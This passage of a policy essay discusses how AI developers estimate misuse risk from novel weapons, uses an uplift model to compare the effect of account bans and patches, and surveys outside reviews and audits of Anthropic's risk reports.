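But numerical estimates can be just as vague. By thezvi's account, the August report estimates the risk that well-resourced groups will build and use a novel weapon. It gives each group a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use within a decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range in which a halving of the risk by safeguards would hardly be visible.

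The uplift model is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating total deaths. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when a developer calculates what share of the added risk its safeguards remove. In the worked case, that share falls from about three-quarters to a third when accounts become cheap, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000. The share still depends on how long people persist, which nobody has measured well.

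Outside reviews have given little attention to bans and patches. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, but that review didn't cover the misuse safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 0% for monitoring changes in outside risk, because its risk indicators covered only what the models can do. It noted that the company's channels for reporting vulnerabilities could supply an indicator of outside risk. Black-market prices for accounts could be another.

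No real developer appears to have published a safety case with measured numbers for its bans or patches, though the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper includes them in its own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reports that the trust hasn't asked for one.
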